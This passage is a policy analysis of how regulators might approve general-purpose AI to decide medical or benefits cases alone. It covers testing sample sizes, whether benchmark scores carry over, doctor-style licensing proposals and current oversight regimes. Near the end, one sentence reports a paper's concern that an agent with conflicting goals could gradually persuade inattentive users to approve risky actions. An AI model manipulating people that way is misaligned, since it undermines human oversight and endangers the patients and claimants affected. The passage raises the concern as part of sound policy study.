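Suppose the agency wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 cases without an error. If the assistant handles 1,000 kinds of decision, and results for one kind reveal nothing about the others, it needs

1,000 × 300 = 300,000 error-free cases.

If one expert spends an hour on each case to establish the right answer, the work takes about 170 person-years. With three experts per case, it would take about 500 person-years.

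Even this estimate is low. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, so it would fail the test for most kinds of decision. A test that allowed some errors would require more cases. If the true error rate were exactly 1% for every kind, about 50 of the 1,000 kinds would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, the agency would need nearly 1,000 error-free cases for each, or almost a million in total.

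If results carried over perfectly from one kind to another, 300 cases would be enough for all 1,000 kinds. If the kinds fell into 20 families and results carried over only within a family, the agency would need 6,000 cases. The number needed therefore depends almost entirely on how far the system's results carry over, which is an empirical question.

Mixing all the kinds into one sample doesn't avoid the question, because the sample would probably contain no claim involving a rare disease. The assistant could pass on average and still be wrong about every such claim.

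### Do results carry over between tasks?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other public scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points.

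This is strong evidence that general ability carries over, but the predictions are much too imprecise to base an approval on. If the method predicts 99% accuracy and is four points too high, the true error rate is 5% instead of 1%. Some of the prediction error comes from the scores, because companies test their models differently, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. Cleaner data might improve the predictions.

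*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Psychologists often interpret such a factor in people as general intelligence, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that in language models it may partly reflect model size. Either way, the factor shows that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A regulator, however, needs to know whether a particular model is reliable at everything it will be allowed to do, and even the best available model on average can handle one kind of claim badly.

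Tests in medicine suggest that exam results carry over only partly to practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, and 45% to 69% on benchmarks that imitate clinical work. The two kinds of benchmark are scored differently, which may explain part of the gap. In a study cited by the review that is easier to interpret, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case summary to 62.7% when they had to talk with the patient over several turns.

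Diabetic eye screening gives the most direct comparison with an existing approval. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on a public set of retinal photographs. General-purpose models had already done well on the exam that American ophthalmologists take in training. On the photographs, the best of the four, GPT-4o, reached a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 63%, with its threshold set to catch most of the disease. It would refer about 421 of the 1,000 people in the earlier screening example, including 333 who didn't need a referral, compared with about 171 referrals for IDx-DR.

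The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. Abràmoff, who founded IDx, also has a stake in the comparison. But the test was easier than the IDx-DR trial in some ways, because the models may have seen the photographs in training and no novice had to take new ones. Good exam scores clearly did not reliably predict good performance on this task.

### The argument for licensing AI like a doctor

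One argument is that society could accept AI judgment as it accepts a doctor's, without testing every decision in advance. A doctor passes exams that sample medical knowledge, treats patients under supervision for several years, and then practises alone, sometimes treating conditions she has never seen.

Hunt and colleagues add that licensing boards assume doctors are accurate at particular tasks and rarely measure whether they are. Since ophthalmologists often miss eye disease that a reading centre identifies, many would fail the test the FDA set for software. This weakens the demand that AI prove itself on each task before use, but it also weakens the case for licensing, since it suggests that a licence can hide poor performance on a specific task in humans too.

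The shortage of doctors is also a motive for letting AI systems decide without sign-off. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the number of doctors limits how much care AI can add by assisting them. He argued that only systems that handle some cases with little or no supervision could close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

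Oscar Freyer and colleagues in Dresden treat licensing as a distant option for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) describes their plan. For now, regulators could choose not to enforce some device rules or classify some systems as something other than medical devices. In the medium term, companies could volunteer for alternative approval routes that rely on data from actual use, and regulators could send companies that misbehave back to the ordinary route. Licensing would come only in the long term, with agents training somewhat like doctors and gaining autonomy as they demonstrate safe performance. Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term routes the most realistic. They think regulatory sandboxes take too much of a regulator's time to work on a large scale.

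Three American proposals would make the medical model the main route. Eric Bressman and colleagues published the first in November 2025. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard published the second in March 2026, and Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the third in April.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|---|
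| Exams | New "AI national board examinations" | Certification exams that doctors take | All three US licensing exams and relevant specialty exams, at or above the human median |
| Supervised practice | "Residency" at accredited health systems | Supervision by expert clinicians | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Afterwards | Yearly retesting; each hospital decides what the AI may do there | Retraining and recertification | Licence for a defined scope, renewed every one or two years |
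| Who oversees it | A federal digital board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | The FDA or a new public–private board | A new federal office whose certificates bind the states |

The proposals have similar stages but differ in what approval would mean in law. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that Patel and Blumenthal call their plan an oversight mechanism and "not a regulatory scheme". Their certificate could show that a system had met a standard without giving it permission to practise. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create a licence. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that they define autonomous clinical AI as systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

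They also disagree about what to license. Bressman and colleagues would begin with a "core license" for the base model, as Dattani (2025) reports in *From Software to Practitioner*. Bergman argues that the risk to patients lies in how a clinic uses a model, so his licence would cover one scope of practice in one kind of setting. In his example, an AI at a rural clinic without doctors could take histories and recommend next steps but couldn't prescribe without a clinician. Doctronic's software will have more authority over prescriptions than this in Utah if it reaches the second phase.

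The Bressman plan is more specific about liability than Bergman's proposal. According to Penn LDI, the supervising clinician and the institution would be responsible for riskier functions or restricted licences, and developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. Bergman would give the clinic or hospital much of the responsibility, including the duty to test the system on its own patients.

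Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the Bressman plan "a clever thought experiment" with critical details missing. They thought a central regulator would still have to look for a model's particular dangers before release, and doubted whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise.

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American think tank, would move faster. It would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider, with a two-year provisional licence and compulsory insurance. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. Its highest autonomy level would let AI diagnose, treat and prescribe alone, even in critical conditions.

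According to the institute's summary, AI services are presumed authorized under the bill unless someone identifies a specific risk. This reverses the burden of proof in the earlier approvals, where IDx had to show that its software worked before anyone could use it. The bill also classifies autonomous clinical AI as a professional service instead of a federally regulated device, but a state's classification can't exempt a company from federal device law.

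### What an exam can predict

Exams work for doctors partly because human candidates share experience and abilities that the exams therefore don't test. Someone who correctly answers a question about insulin doses has almost certainly also spent years with patients, can tell when a number is absurd, and will notice if a patient is confused. A language model may answer the same question correctly without any of that experience or those abilities.

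Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a technical version of this objection. Test designers choose and score questions using the answers of a particular human population. Before comparing another group's scores with theirs, a researcher needs to check for measurement invariance, which means that

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Two test-takers with the same underlying ability should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. This condition fails if a model can reach a high score by recalling similar questions from its training data, and the score then no longer predicts what it would for a doctor.

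People can misjudge where a model will succeed, even after seeing some of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people making such predictions. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the tasks people chose for them, because their good answers had led people to trust them on tasks they would get wrong. A licensing board that had seen a model pass every exam could make the same misjudgment.

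Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that all three American plans also require supervised practice. Supervisors would see directly whether the system notices a confused patient, without needing a theory of why. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, make a similar case about human doctors in intensive care, arguing that training programmes should combine exams with observation at work and reduce supervision one activity at a time. But they acknowledge that assessors vary, may be biased, and often have few chances to watch trainees.

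Supervised practice tests only the cases that turn up. If clinicians reviewed 10,000 cases spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of decision, they would see only ten of each kind, too few to rule out frequent errors. With a human trainee, the supervisor assumes that a doctor who is careful with familiar cases will also be careful with unfamiliar ones. Treating an AI the same way would again assume that its behavior carries over from tested cases to untested ones.

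AI has a large advantage here because copies of the same system can practise in many clinics at once, and the results count for all of them. If 100 clinics each reviewed 15 cases a day, they would reach 300,000 in 200 days. The clinicians' time would be expensive, but this is feasible for common decisions. For rare ones, testers would have to use invented patients or old records, because a condition that accounts for one case in 100,000 would need about 30 million cases to produce 300 examples. If the developer replaces the model during those 200 days, some of the evidence may no longer apply.

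### Three ways to extend an approval

A regulator could approve a general-purpose system for one decision at a time, for a role such as nurse or benefits examiner, or as a whole.

Hunt and colleagues outline the narrowest version. A company would take a general-purpose model, fix its instructions, inputs, possible outputs and thresholds for one task, and prove its accuracy on that task. State medical boards would license the resulting system, at first only to assist clinicians. This approach doesn't assume that accuracy on one task carries over to others, and it closely follows the IDx-DR precedent. But Hunt and colleagues say that a rigorous clinical study often costs tens of millions of dollars, and at $10 million each, 1,000 studies would cost $10 billion, so companies would seek approval only for common or profitable decisions.

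Approval by role would cover many kinds of decision on the evidence of a sample. If a regulator has a list of the role's tasks, it need not simply assume that results on the sample carry over to the rest. Suppose a role involves 1,000 kinds of decision. The regulator picks 50 at random, without telling the developer which, and tests the system on 300 cases of each. If the system makes no errors in those 15,000 cases, it could still fail such a test on up to 3/50, or 6%, of all the kinds, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

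That leaves as many as 60 unreliable kinds of decision, and nobody would know which they were. Testing 300 kinds would reduce the number to about ten but would require 90,000 cases. A regulator might accept this for a role in which mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. For a role that includes a few kinds of decision in which a mistake could kill someone, it could test each of those separately and sample the rest.

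A role's tasks are easier to sample when the role is narrow. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests credentialing specific AI-assisted workflows instead of whole practitioners. A regulator could list the tasks involved in "renewing blood pressure medicines for stable adults" fairly completely, but would find that much harder for "practising primary care".

Approving the whole system would require test results to carry over to tasks that nobody has listed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to a design for such approval. It proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The levels range from one where the user directs the agent's work to one where she can only watch the agent and switch it off. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves,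 and the outside body would run its own tests.

Each of these certificates applies only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment, and the developer has to renew it if any of these changes. This would help with the "scope creep" that Michelle Mello warned of in Utah, in which, as TechTarget describes it, a company could significantly change an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. However, the certificate limits how independently an agent acts and doesn't establish that the agent's decisions about benefits or medicines are right.

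| Approach | Evidence needed in the 1,000-kind example | What the regulator takes on trust | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time | 300 clean cases for each kind it approves | That later cases resemble the test cases | IDx-DR |
| By role | 15,000 clean cases, if 60 unreliable kinds are tolerable | That the list of tasks is complete, and that the untested failures are bearable | Medical licensing, for people |
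| The whole system | No fixed amount, since nobody can list the tasks | That results carry over to everything | None |

The existing approvals support the first approach well. They give some support to the second for narrow roles, since Utah is already trying something similar with groups of medicines. But they don't show that a broad professional licence would be safe, and they provide no support for the third approach.

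All three approaches also rely on the system staying within its limits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

### What current oversight of general-purpose models covers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that complies may offer its model in Europe, but a benefits agency that wanted the model to decide claims alone would still need to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, most likely through a law authorizing the automated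 decision.

California's registry of AI auditors could make audits more trustworthy, which would help any of the three approaches. But a favourable audit doesn't permit a system to approve a claim or treat a patient.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the agreement is voluntary and calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of this authorizes their models to decide anyone's case. An earlier executive order suggested voluntary government review of some powerful models before release. Bergman told Penn LDI that such a review examines the model, but the clinical risk arises where a clinic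 uses it.

An AI system's authority to make a decision has to come from the law that governs that decision, such as a medical practice act or a benefits statute. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the FDA authorized the software and state law permitted it to prescribe.
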